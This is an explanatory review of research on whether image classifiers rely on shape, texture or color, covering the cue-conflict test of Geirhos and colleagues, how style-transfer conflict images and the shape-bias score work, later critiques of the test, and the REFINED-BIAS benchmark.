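# Shape, Texture and Color: Which Cue Vision Networks Learn When Several Predict the Label

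## The question and the terms

An image classifier learns from labeled pictures by finding features that predict the labels. In ordinary photographs, every elephant has both an elephant's outline and its gray, wrinkled skin, so a rule that identifies elephants by outline fits the training photographs as well as one that identifies them by skin. A neural network trained on those photographs will learn one of these rules or some mixture of them. Research on shape, texture and color in vision networks examines which it learns and why.

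Outline and skin are *cues*, meaning properties of an image that can indicate its label. Some authors call them features, but keeping "feature" for what a network has learned internally is less confusing. Two cues are *redundant* when each predicts the training label perfectly, and the training data then cannot show which one the labelers had in mind.

The usual check on a classifier does not show which cue it uses. A researcher splits the labeled pictures at random, trains the network on one part and measures its accuracy on the other. Because the split is random, the elephants in the test pictures also have both the outline and the skin, so a network that uses only skin will score as well as one that uses only outlines.

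*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so a network could use shape, the number of white pixels, or location to predict the label. The trained network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between location and label. This means it had learned to use location, not shape or pixel count.

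What exposes the rule, then, is an image on which the candidate rules give different answers. For the elephant problem the standard example is a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The outline rule gives "cat" and the skin rule gives "elephant". (Networks trained on ImageNet, the best-known collection of labeled photographs, turned out to answer mostly by the skin.)

The training labels do not favor either rule, so something else must determine which one the network learns. This is called *inductive bias*. Geirhos and colleagues use the term for all the assumptions that a model incorporates, and they list four sources: the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) and the optimization procedure. A narrower sense leaves out the training data, so that inductive bias is whatever in the learner makes it settle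 on one of several rules that fit the data equally well. The narrower sense suits the elephant problem better because it separates what the photographs contribute from what the learner contributes. For example, the network in the stars and moons experiment was fully connected, meaning that every unit in its first layer receives every pixel, so it could easily tie a label to a position. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut because of how it is built, so it would have had to learn a different rule from the same pictures.

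### Shape, texture and color

Most later work takes its definitions from Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They define an object's *shape* as the set of contours that describe its three-dimensional form. Shape is broader than the silhouette, which is only the object's outline in the flat image. For example, the edge of an elephant's ear where it lies against the neck is part of the shape but not the silhouette.

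Geirhos and colleagues define *texture* as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as elephant skin, where one patch looks much like the next. A texture can therefore contain small shapes. A single bottle is not a texture, since its neck differs from its base, but a picture filled with many bottles side by side is one. Geirhos and colleagues used such pictures as the "texture" of man-made objects that have no distinctive surface.

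*Color* is the hue of the object, regardless of its contours or surface pattern. In photographs it tends to correlate with texture (elephant skin is gray). Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew ten shapes in every combination of ten textures and ten colors so that each cue could vary independently.

Shape can be global or local. *Global shape* is the overall outline and the arrangement of the parts, which *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) describes as the global configuration of the local components. *Local shape* is the contour of a small part, such as the curve of a cup's handle. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, showed that a network can use local shape without global shape. They took six black silhouettes that VGG-19, a convolutional network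 trained on ImageNet, had recognized, and rearranged the parts so that the overall outline was wrong but most of the local edges survived. The right label was still among the network's top five guesses for five of the six. People who saw the same pictures for one second correctly named 23% of them. The researchers then kept the original outline but cut a sawtooth pattern into its edge. The right label was among VGG-19's top five guesses for none of these six pictures, while people correctly named 92%.

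Six pictures is a small sample, but *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox of psychological tests for vision networks, describes a later experiment with 40 silhouettes from each of nine ImageNet classes. One half of each silhouette was replaced with its mirror image and lined up with the other half so that the object stayed in one piece. The networks did about as well on these as on intact silhouettes, and people did much worse.

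Texture is local, but *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) states explicitly that a local cue can be shape-like or texture-like. The contrast between shape and texture therefore differs from the contrast between global and local, and some of the older evidence about texture is really evidence about locality.

### Networks, training images and decoders

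A *convolutional network* slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds wherever a particular pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each later layer applies filters to the responses of the layer before it, so its units draw on larger areas of the image. The last layers turn the responses into a probability for each class. Training adjusts the numbers in the filters, a little at a time, to reduce the error on labeled images. AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet, listed roughly in order of appearance, are convolutional networks.

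A *vision transformer* cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then apply attention, which updates each patch with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches. Distant parts of the image can therefore influence each other from the first layer, whereas in a convolutional network this takes many layers.

*ImageNet* is a collection of labeled images, most of them photographs. The version these studies generally use has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Researchers often report *top-5 accuracy*, the share of test images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses.

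*Augmentation* means randomly changing the training images while keeping their labels. For example, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) enlarged the training set in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* by using several crops and mirror-flips of each picture. Other common augmentations blur the image or alter its colors.

A *linear decoder* is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations to find out what information they carry. Hermann and Lampinen freeze a trained network and train a single linear layer on the activations of one of its layers to predict the shape, texture or color of the object in the image. The network itself may have been trained on a different task. If the decoder succeeds, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it when it classifies images.

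### Two views before 2019

According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), the initial and widely held belief was that networks recognize objects much as textbooks describe human vision. In this view, early layers find edges, later layers combine them into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combine the parts into cars. Geirhos and colleagues named this the *shape hypothesis*.

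Images of what individual units respond to did much to make it plausible that networks learn a hierarchy of shapes. Zeiler and Fergus worked with a network much like AlexNet. To find what had activated one part of a layer, they set all the other activations in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, back to the pixels, which produced an image of the pattern responsible. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and color, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards and dogs. Other images fit a hierarchy of shapes less well. The third layer responded to mesh patterns and other textures, and one group of fifth-layer units that seemed to respond to unrelated objects was responding to the grass behind them. The method also does not show whether a unit that responds to dog faces is responding to the arrangement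 of eyes and nose, or to fur and a dark round spot in any arrangement.

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, tested behavior instead. They showed drawings of 61 everyday objects to three networks trained on photographs. The networks named 80 to 90% of the colored drawings correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15 points on grayscale versions and by about another 30 on plain black silhouettes. This was still well above chance, even though the silhouettes showed only contour. The researchers also used nine invented forms that varied in their proportions (tall, square or wide) and in their character (spiky, smooth or cube-like). People tend to group such forms by character, and the networks' final outputs clustered the same way. These results are good evidence that the networks were sensitive to contours of some kind.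 But a silhouette preserves local contours as well as the global outline, so one would also expect the silhouette result from a network of the sort Baker and colleagues described.

The rival view, the *texture hypothesis*, is that textures matter more than global shape when these networks recognize objects. Geirhos and colleagues named it and assembled it from findings others had made for other purposes. In one of these, from 2015, Leon Gatys and coworkers summarized a network's activations by recording which filter responses occur together in an image, but not where they occur. A linear classifier using only this summary was almost as accurate as the original network.

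*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019; in circulation by 2018) modifies a ResNet-50 to process only small image patches. The resulting network, BagNet, computes the evidence for each class separately in each patch and averages it over all patches, so it has no information about how the patches fit together. Brendel and Bethge remark that, for such a model, five loose wheels would be better evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the image area, BagNet reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. With patches of 17 by 17 it reached 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%.

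BagNet's result supports the claim that *local* information is nearly enough to solve ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues drew the slightly stronger conclusion that texture recognition alone could, in principle, solve it. But many of the patches most informative to BagNet were not textures. It recognized flamingos by their beaks, and the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it up.

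BagNet shows which cues can be enough for a network, but not which cues ordinary networks use. To test ordinary networks, Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with a texture-synthesis method that preserves an image's local statistics but rearranges its parts. People find many of these images very hard to recognize, but VGG-16's accuracy on them was 79.4%, compared with 90.1% on the clean images. This is direct evidence that VGG-16 needs little global structure. It is less clear how far this result applies to other networks, because the synthesis method does not work for ResNet and similar architectures. In a separate test, Brendel and Bethge masked patches singly and together and found that distant parts of the image interact more in deeper networks than in VGG-16.

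Sketches are the opposite case because they keep shape but remove texture. Ballester and Araujo (2016), in *On the Performance of GoogLeNet and AlexNet Applied to Sketches*, tested two photo-trained networks on hand-drawn sketches from nine everyday categories. They had expected the networks to do about as well as people. Instead, AlexNet's top ten guesses included "safety pin" for 79 of the 80 airplanes, and GoogLeNet's included "hook, claw" for all 80. For horses, AlexNet ranked the correct label about 720th out of 1,000 on average. Results were better for birds, with an average rank of 27.

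The networks' failure on sketches does not show that they had learned nothing about shape. Their training data contained almost no line drawings, and thin black lines on white paper resemble safety pins more than anything else in ImageNet. Ballester and Araujo raise the possibility that reading sketches is a separate skill, which people have had a chance to learn. Networks trained on sketches do recognize them. *Sketch-a-Net that Beats Humans* (2015) reports a network that outperforms people, who score 73.1% on the full set of 250 categories, and an AlexNet retrained on sketches that gets 68.6%. An AlexNet trained only on ImageNet, with a new classifier fitted to its internal activations, gets 67.1%. So the photo-trained network's activations held most of the information needed to tell sketches apart, even though its own answers were useless. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem,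 meaning that shape information may be present in a network but overridden by other cues when the network classifies.

### Testing trained networks and controlling the training images

All the evidence above comes from networks trained mainly on photographs, so the results apply to the networks people actually use. But a preference for texture in these networks would have two possible explanations. Texture may be easier to learn than shape, or it may be the better guide to ImageNet's labels, in which case any sensible learner would favor it. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how often each cue alone gives the right label, and Hermann and Lampinen call these statistics "unknown and uncontrolled" for ImageNet. Outline and skin were perfectly redundant in the elephant example, but they may not be in real photographs, where animals stand half hidden behind trees or face the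 camera so that the outline is hard to read.

The other kind of study starts from the training images, with the experimenter generating simple synthetic pictures and deciding how often each cue agrees with the label. If every triangle is red and every red object is a triangle, shape and color predict the label equally well, so a network that relies on color cannot be doing so because color was more reliable. The remaining explanations are the learner and the way the experimenter drew the cues. The drawing matters because a different choice of sizes could make either cue easier to pick up. In Hermann and Lampinen's images, for instance, a 10-by-10-pixel region is enough to identify any of the textures, while the shapes span up to 128 pixels.

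## The cue-conflict test and its first results

Geirhos and colleagues made a set of test pictures, including the cat with an elephant's skin, to decide between the shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis. Each picture is a *cue-conflict image*, meaning its shape comes from one class and its texture from another. The researchers tested four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet on these pictures, and all four named the texture class more often than the shape class.

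### Making a cue-conflict image

Each conflict image combines two others. The *content image* is a photograph of one object, such as a cat, on a white background, and it supplies the shape. The *texture image* shows one surface, such as elephant skin, from edge to edge. Geirhos and colleagues merged the two with a style-transfer algorithm. *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016) introduced this algorithm to repaint photographs in the style of well-known artworks.

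The algorithm needs a network of its own. Gatys and colleagues used VGG-19, which had already learned to recognize objects, and kept its weights fixed throughout. Only the picture changes. The algorithm begins with random noise, passes it through VGG-19, and compares the activations with those that the cat photograph and the elephant skin produce. It then calculates how each pixel should change to bring the activations closer, adjusts the pixels, and repeats the cycle until the picture matches both sources as well as it can. This is why the method is known as iterative style transfer. (It is too slow for a million images, so Geirhos and colleagues used a faster method to make Stylized-ImageNet, their repainted copy of ImageNet.)

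The comparison with the cat photograph uses a *content loss*. Take one layer $l$ of VGG-19, with $N_l$ filters, each of which gives a response at each of $M_l$ positions in the image. Let $F^l_{ij}$ be the response of filter $i$ at position $j$ to the picture under construction, and let $P^l_{ij}$ be the same filter's response at that position to the content image. Then

$$L_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\left(F^l_{ij} - P^l_{ij}\right)^2$$

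The sum compares the two images filter by filter and position by position, so the loss is small only if the same patterns occur in the same places in both.

The layer used to match content determines how much of the cat photograph's detail is preserved. When Gatys and colleagues reconstructed a photograph from the activations of a single layer, lower layers reproduced almost every pixel, while higher layers preserved the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixel values. For style transfer, they matched content at a fairly high layer, the second in VGG-19's fourth block, where a 224 by 224 pixel image has become a 28 by 28 grid of positions. When they used a lower layer, the painting's texture looked as if it were blended over the photograph. With the higher layer, the photograph's edges and colors changed to suit the painting. A conflict image needs this kind of change, because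 if the cat's fur remains under the elephant skin, the image still has a cat's texture.

The comparison with the elephant skin has to ignore position. As *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) explains, textures are stationary by definition, so a description of a texture should not depend on where in the image anything is. The description that meets this requirement is the *Gram matrix*, a table with one row and one column for each filter in the layer:

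$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_k F^l_{ik} F^l_{jk}$$

To get one entry of the Gram matrix, the algorithm multiplies the responses of filters $i$ and $j$ at every position $k$ and adds up the products. Suppose one filter responds to dark creases, another to gray patches, and the image has only four positions. If both filters respond with strength 1 at the first and third positions and 0 elsewhere, the entry for the pair is 2. If both respond at the second and fourth positions instead, the entry is still 2. But if the creases are at the first and third positions and the gray patches are at the second and fourth, the entry is 0. The Gram matrix therefore records which patterns occur together, but not where. In the 2015 work, Gatys's linear classifier came close to the accuracy of the original network using this summary.

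Let $A^l$ be the Gram matrix of the texture image. The *style loss* adds up the differences between the two matrices over several layers:

$$L_{\text{style}} = \sum_l w_l \frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij} - A^l_{ij}\right)^2$$

The weights $w_l$ determine how much each layer counts. Gatys and colleagues used the first layer of each of VGG-19's five blocks and weighted them equally. Filters in higher layers respond to larger patches of the image, so including those layers preserves local structure on a larger scale. A conflict image with the texture of a field of clocks can therefore contain recognizable pieces of clock face, though in no particular place. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) still generates textures by matching Gram matrices, but weights the layers slightly differently.

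The algorithm minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{style}}$$

The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ sets the balance between content and style. At a ratio of 1/10, the photographs that Gatys and colleagues repainted were easy to recognize but had little of the painting's style. At 1/10,000, they became texture with hardly any trace of the original scene. Most of the published examples use ratios between 1/2,000 and 1/200.

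Gatys and colleagues point out that usually no picture matches both sources perfectly, so each conflict image is a compromise. Some of the cat's own surface may remain, and fitting the elephant skin to the cat may distort the skin's pattern. The style loss also transfers the texture image's colors, so the test sets shape against texture and color together. A network could answer "elephant" because of the gray as well as the wrinkles. Since the Gram matrix covers the whole image, the elephant skin can also spread over the white background.

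### The images and the 16 categories

Geirhos and colleagues chose 16 everyday categories: five animals (elephant, bear, dog, cat and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six other objects (chair, oven, clock, knife, bottle and keyboard). They collected 160 object photographs, ten per category, and 48 texture images, three per category. Most came from web image searches for the object's name followed by "white background" or "texture". When the searches found too few, they took images from ImageNet's validation set and, if necessary, made the background white by hand.

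The test set has 1,280 images, because people were also tested and this was as many as one person could get through in a single session. Combining every object with every texture would have given 7,680. There are 256 ways to pair a shape category with a texture category, and each pair has five images, made from objects and textures chosen at random from those categories.

The full set has 1,280 images, but later papers often give the number as 1,200. In 16 of the 256 pairings, the shape and the texture come from the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. With five images per pairing, 80 images therefore have no cue conflict. Geirhos and colleagues excluded these when they computed the bias. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) also excludes them and describes the set as 1,200 images. TensorFlow,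 a machine-learning library, distributes all 1,280 with a note about the matching ones.

The networks were trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and many of these, such as "tabby cat" and "Siamese cat", are much narrower than the 16 categories. To match the classes to the categories, Geirhos and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings, so that every kind of cat counts as a cat. Hermann and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in a category to get the category's probability.

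The cat and elephant images show how this works. For the cat photograph, ResNet-50 gave 71.1% to tabby cat, 17.3% to gray fox and 3.3% to Siamese cat, so "cat" gets at least 74.4%. For the elephant skin alone, it gave 81.4% to Indian elephant, 10.3% to indri (a kind of lemur) and 8.2% to black swan. For the conflict image, it gave 63.9%, 26.4% and 9.6% to the same three classes in the same order, so its answer was elephant. The indri belongs to none of the 16 categories, so its 26.4% does not count toward any answer.

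Geirhos and colleagues used an object photograph or texture image only if all four networks classified it correctly, and replaced any that were misclassified. Without this check, a network that did not call a cat with elephant skin an elephant might be unable to recognize elephant skin even when it fills the whole image, so its answer would not be evidence that it prefers shape.

The check is stricter for texture than for shape, though. A texture image does not show the outline of a whole elephant, so a network has to recognize the elephant from its surface and local details. An object photograph contains both cues, so a network could pass the check by recognizing the cat's fur, even if it could not recognize the same cat from its shape.

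### Images with one cue missing

Geirhos and colleagues also used a simpler test of whether a network uses texture, which is to remove the texture. They made three altered versions of the 160 object photographs: grayscale images, black silhouettes on white, and line drawings produced by an edge detector. They had to check the silhouettes by hand, since software could not distinguish objects that should be solid, such as a car wheel, from those that should keep a hole, such as a doughnut. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly. Guessing would get about 6%.

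| Images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grayscale | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Silhouettes | 44 | 49 | 48 | 54 |
| Edge drawings | 40 | 28 | 24 | 18 |
| Textures only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The networks scored 100% on the original photographs and the textures because Geirhos and colleagues had kept only images that all four networks got right. Removing color from the photographs, which left shape and texture in place, made almost no difference to the scores. Kubilius and colleagues had found a bigger loss when they removed color from drawings. Neither result shows how a network would choose if color and shape pointed to different classes.

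The networks' accuracy was much lower on the silhouettes and edge drawings. People did better, scoring 75% on the silhouettes and 87% on the edge drawings. Networks often do badly on images that differ greatly from their training images, whatever the difference is, so their low accuracy here does not necessarily mean that they had learned little about shape. Geirhos and colleagues saw the same problem with the sketches that AlexNet and GoogLeNet took for safety pins and hooks.

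In the table, ResNet-50 was the best of the four networks on silhouettes and the worst on edge drawings, while AlexNet was the worst on silhouettes and the best on edge drawings. Both kinds of image remove the texture and keep the outline, so if accuracy on them measured only how well a network uses contours, the networks should rank in a similar order on both. With only 160 images and small differences between the networks on silhouettes, this is weak evidence that something besides shape affects the scores.

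Conflict images were meant to avoid the problem. They have texture and color throughout, so their statistics are closer to those of photographs. Each image also contains competing evidence for two classes, so the test does not rely on comparing accuracy on different kinds of picture. It is harder to say whether the images are close enough to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a substantial fraction of them seemed hard for both people and networks to recognize.

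### The score

Three numbers describe a network's answers to the conflict images. *Shape match* is the percentage of images that the network puts in the shape category, and *texture match* is the percentage that it puts in the texture category. *Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among the answers that fit either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape match}}{\text{shape match} + \text{texture match}}$$

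Above 50% the network is shape-biased, and below 50% it is texture-biased.

For example, Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in the ordinary way as a baseline. Its shape match was 11.7% and its texture match was 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. Of the 1,200 images, it gave the shape category for about 140, the texture category for about 581, and some third category for about 479.

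The shape bias leaves out these 479 images, about 40% of the set, because the network named neither the shape nor the texture. For a cat with elephant skin, such an answer might be "bird" or "oven". It is not obvious why a network with a strong preference for texture would give so many of these answers, since the networks in the original study recognized every texture image on its own. The style transfer may have spoiled some of the textures, because it has to compromise between the two source images. In other images, weak evidence for both cues may have added up to a third answer. The shape bias does not distinguish between these two explanations.

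Dividing by the sum keeps a network from looking less shape-biased merely because it often matches neither cue. But it also means that very different networks can have a shape bias of 50%. A network that always answers with the category of one of the two cues, and picks shape half the time, scores 50%. So does one that guesses at random among the 16 categories, because it matches the shape and the texture equally often, at about 6% each. Shape match and texture match are needed alongside the ratio to tell the two apart.

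### The first results

In the original test, Geirhos and colleagues found a shape bias of 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet, compared with 95.9% for people. All four networks were texture-biased. Among answers that fit one of the cues, VGG-16's matched texture nearly five times as often as shape, while AlexNet's were fairly close to evenly split.

The percentages are easy to misread. AlexNet's 42.9% does not mean that it named the shape of 42.9% of the images, because answers that fit neither cue are left out. The later tests by Hermann and colleagues give the complete breakdown for three of the four architectures, using networks that had the usual ImageNet training with random crops:

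| Network | Shape bias, Geirhos and colleagues | Shape bias, Hermann and colleagues | Shape match | Texture match | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 11.2% | 7.6% | 60.1% | 32.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 28.2% | 16.4% | 41.8% | 41.8% |

The last three columns are from Hermann and colleagues' networks, and "neither" is the share of answers left after subtracting the shape and texture matches. AlexNet named the shape of only about one image in six. It had the highest shape bias of the three networks partly because it named the texture less often. Its answers matched neither cue as often as they matched the texture.

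The two sets of results agree on the order of the networks and the direction of the bias, but their figures for AlexNet are almost 15 points apart. Geirhos and colleagues downloaded a pretrained AlexNet, whereas Hermann and colleagues trained their own. The gap could come from differences in training or in how the two teams turned 1,000 outputs into 16. An architecture's shape bias is therefore less certain than a figure with one decimal place suggests, and a difference of a few points between networks from different papers means little.

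AlexNet's result also shows that a network's preference for a cue can differ from its ability to use it. AlexNet had the highest shape bias of the four networks in the original test but the lowest accuracy on silhouettes. A texture-biased network that recognizes outlines well would be the reverse case, and an example of the latency problem that Baker and colleagues described.

VGG-16 had the strongest texture bias in both sets of results, and it is a close relative of VGG-19, the network that Gatys and colleagues used for style transfer. Hermann and colleagues note that the conflict images depend on features from networks trained on ImageNet, so they are not independent of the models the test evaluates. The images may have textures that are especially easy for a VGG network to recognize. This would help explain VGG-16's result, but not obviously why ResNet-50, which has a different design,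 classified images by texture four times as often as by shape.

Geirhos and colleagues got results similar to those of the four networks with ResNet-152, a much deeper network, DenseNet-121, a very wide one, and SqueezeNet, a very compact one. They also compared two versions of ResNet-101, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Open Images, a different collection of labeled photographs. Both had a similar texture bias, so the bias is not specific to ImageNet. It could come from photographs in general, from the networks, or from the way people train them.

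To check how much the result depends on style transfer, Geirhos and colleagues made a second kind of conflict image without it. They used the black silhouettes as stencils to cut objects out of texture images, so a cat's outline might contain elephant skin on a plain white background. For variety, they rotated the 48 textures to ten angles, which gave them 480 to cut from. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images. Geirhos and colleagues consider the results broadly in line with the style-transfer results but much harder to interpret, because a texture inside a silhouette does not separate the two cues as cleanly.

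The stencils have a sharp outline against an empty background and keep the texture inside the object, whereas style transfer can spread texture across the whole picture. Since the bias is weaker with the stencils, at least part of the strong preference for texture in the main test may depend on how prominent each cue is in the images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that stylized conflict images can give unstable estimates of the bias. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the texture bias itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*.

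## Objections to the test and other ways to measure cue use

Critics of the cue-conflict test object to making its images by style transfer, summarizing the answers as a ratio, and allowing only 16 answers. Style transfer may exaggerate networks' preference for texture, but the 16-answer limit makes most convolutional networks look less texture-biased than they otherwise would. Several critics have also built their own tests, in which shape and texture never conflict.

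### What style transfer puts into the images

Style transfer copies colors and fragments of objects along with the texture, which makes the answers hard to interpret. In an example from Burgert and colleagues, an image combines the shape of a boat with the texture of a chair. A network that answers "chair" may have recognized some of the chair's contours, but the test would count this use of local shape as use of texture.

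Burgert and colleagues also object that the texture spreads into the background, as when clocks cover a picture of an airplane from edge to edge. Convolutional networks combine responses from the whole image, so a cue that is present everywhere provides more evidence than one present only along an object's contours. A network could therefore classify the picture as a clock without having a general preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues found a weaker texture bias with their stencil images, which fits this explanation.

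Kim and colleagues tested for leakage between the cues. For each class, they measured how accurately networks recognized its shape and its texture in the conflict images. They also measured how accurately networks recognized the class from silhouettes, which show global shape, and from edge drawings, which also show local shape. If style transfer separated the cues cleanly, shape accuracy in the conflict images should correlate across classes with accuracy on both silhouettes and edge drawings, and texture accuracy should correlate with neither. Instead, shape accuracy correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not silhouettes, and texture accuracy correlated somewhat with accuracy on the shape-only images.

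The correlation for texture is weak evidence, because there are only 16 classes and networks may find some of them easy to recognize from any cue. The missing correlation with silhouettes is harder to explain away, and it suggests that the "shape" networks pick up from conflict images is mostly local.

A fair test of preference also needs two cues that are about equally easy to recognize, and researchers can't control this with style transfer. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard with elephant texture and a bear with clock texture in which the keyboard and the bear are almost impossible to see. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture of conflict images. People were right about the shape 78% of the time and about the texture 42% of the time. Convolutional networks that could give any of the 1,000 ImageNet labels were right about the shape 4% of the time and about the texture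 21% of the time.

So the images are unbalanced, but in opposite directions for people and for networks. If people's accuracy is the standard, shape is the clearer cue, so the imbalance alone cannot explain why networks choose texture. It may help explain why so many of the networks' answers match neither cue. Part of the problem is the categories, which came from earlier work on recognizing degraded images. Many of them have a distinctive outline but an uninformative surface, such as the painted metal of a car or a boat.

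### The ratio and the 16 answers

Kim and colleagues compare two networks to show how much the ratio leaves out. One identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, while the other identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second identifies the shape ten times as often.

The ratio can also rise because a network gets worse at texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with Sobel filtering, which turns a picture into a map of its edges, applied to half of the training images. Its shape bias was 24.8%, compared with 19.5% for the baseline network. Its shape match was only slightly higher than the baseline's (12.8% against 11.7%), but its texture match was much lower (38.9% against 48.4%). If only the shape match had changed, the shape bias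 would have been 20.9%. Most of the increase came from the drop in texture match. The network seldom named the shape instead, and the share of answers that matched neither cue rose from 39.9% to 48.3%.

Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of ResNet weights in steps from 32 bits to 2. The networks became less accurate on ImageNet and worse at recognizing shape and texture separately, yet their shape bias on the conflict images rose.

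These objections do not change the direction of the original finding. In the tests by Hermann and colleagues, VGG-16 named the texture about eight times as often as the shape, so no way of combining the two figures would make it shape-biased.

One objection to the test is that limiting a network to 16 answers can change its answer. Suppose a network's best guess for a picture is "rabbit" and its second guess is "cat". If rabbit is not on the list, the test records "cat". If the picture has a cat's shape, the test counts this as recognizing the shape, even though the network's best guess was wrong. Kim and colleagues report that the restriction raises the average accuracy of convolutional networks on the conflict images from 4% to 20% for shape and from 21% to 30% for texture.

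The restriction therefore helps shape more than texture. Kim and colleagues also report the shape bias of 14 convolutional networks with and without the restriction, and it was lower without it in 13 of them. AlexNet's fell from 26.4% to 20.0%, ResNet-50's from 22.2% to 19.4% and VGG-16's from 11.3% to 9.9%. The exception was Inception v3, which rose from 50.4% to 55.8%. This objection casts doubt on the absolute figures but strengthens the case for a texture bias. The restriction is also useful because it gives the networks the same 16 choices as the people in the original study.

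### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test called REFINED-BIAS. Each image shows either a shape or a texture, so there are no conflict images. The 20 classes are all based on ImageNet labels. Ten have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, clock and iPod, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and dishrag. The researchers collected 300 photographs for each class, mostly from the web, for a total of 6,000.

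Software makes a shape image by separating the object from its background, blurring the inside of the object to suppress its texture, and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. It makes a texture image by cutting patches of four sizes from well inside the object's boundary and rearranging them so that no local structure remains. The researchers then inspected the images by hand and removed the failures.

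The score uses the rank of the correct class. For each image $i$, the network gives a score to every one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and $r_i$ is the position of the correct label when one sorts these scores from highest to lowest. The sensitivity to a cue is the average of $1/r_i$ over the $N$ images that show the cue:

$$\text{Shape-Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{shape},i}}, \qquad \text{Texture-Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{texture},i}}$$

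If the correct label comes first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Accuracy would be 33%, with second place and hundredth place counted as equally wrong. The shape preference is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, so it has the same form as shape bias.

An ordinary ResNet-50 has a shape sensitivity of 0.563 and a texture sensitivity of 0.568, so its shape preference is almost exactly 50%. Kim and colleagues measured a shape bias of 22.2% for the same network on the conflict images.

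The 66 people who took the REFINED-BIAS test correctly identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. They also agreed with each other more than people did on the conflict images. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 on the conflict images. Some of this gap comes from the task. People had to name two things in each conflict image, one of which hid the other, while each REFINED-BIAS image had one thing to name and came from a class that the researchers had picked for being distinctive.

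To validate the test, Kim and colleagues scored 32 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. One was a baseline trained with random crops only, and each of the others added one training method. For each type of method, the researchers stated how it should affect shape preference, then checked whether the two tests agreed. A difference from the baseline is usually called statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

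| Added training method | Networks | Expected | Cue-conflict test | REFINED-BIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing pairs of images or masking regions | 8 | more shape | more texture (p = 0.0003) | more shape (p = 0.002) |
| Distorting texture with noise or blur | 5 | more shape | more shape (p = 0.003) | more shape (p = 0.010) |
| Training on images with conflicting cues, labeled by shape | 3 | more shape | no significant change (p = 0.18) | more shape (p = 0.018) |
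| Contrastive learning | 3 | more shape | no significant change (p = 0.68) | more shape (p = 0.009) |
| Adversarial training | 12 | no change | more shape (p = 0.00005) | no significant change (p = 0.49) |

*Contrastive learning* trains a network to respond similarly to differently altered copies of the same picture. *Adversarial training* trains a network on pictures with tiny changes calculated to make it fail, so that it learns to resist such changes. REFINED-BIAS gave the expected result in all five cases, and the cue-conflict test did so in one.

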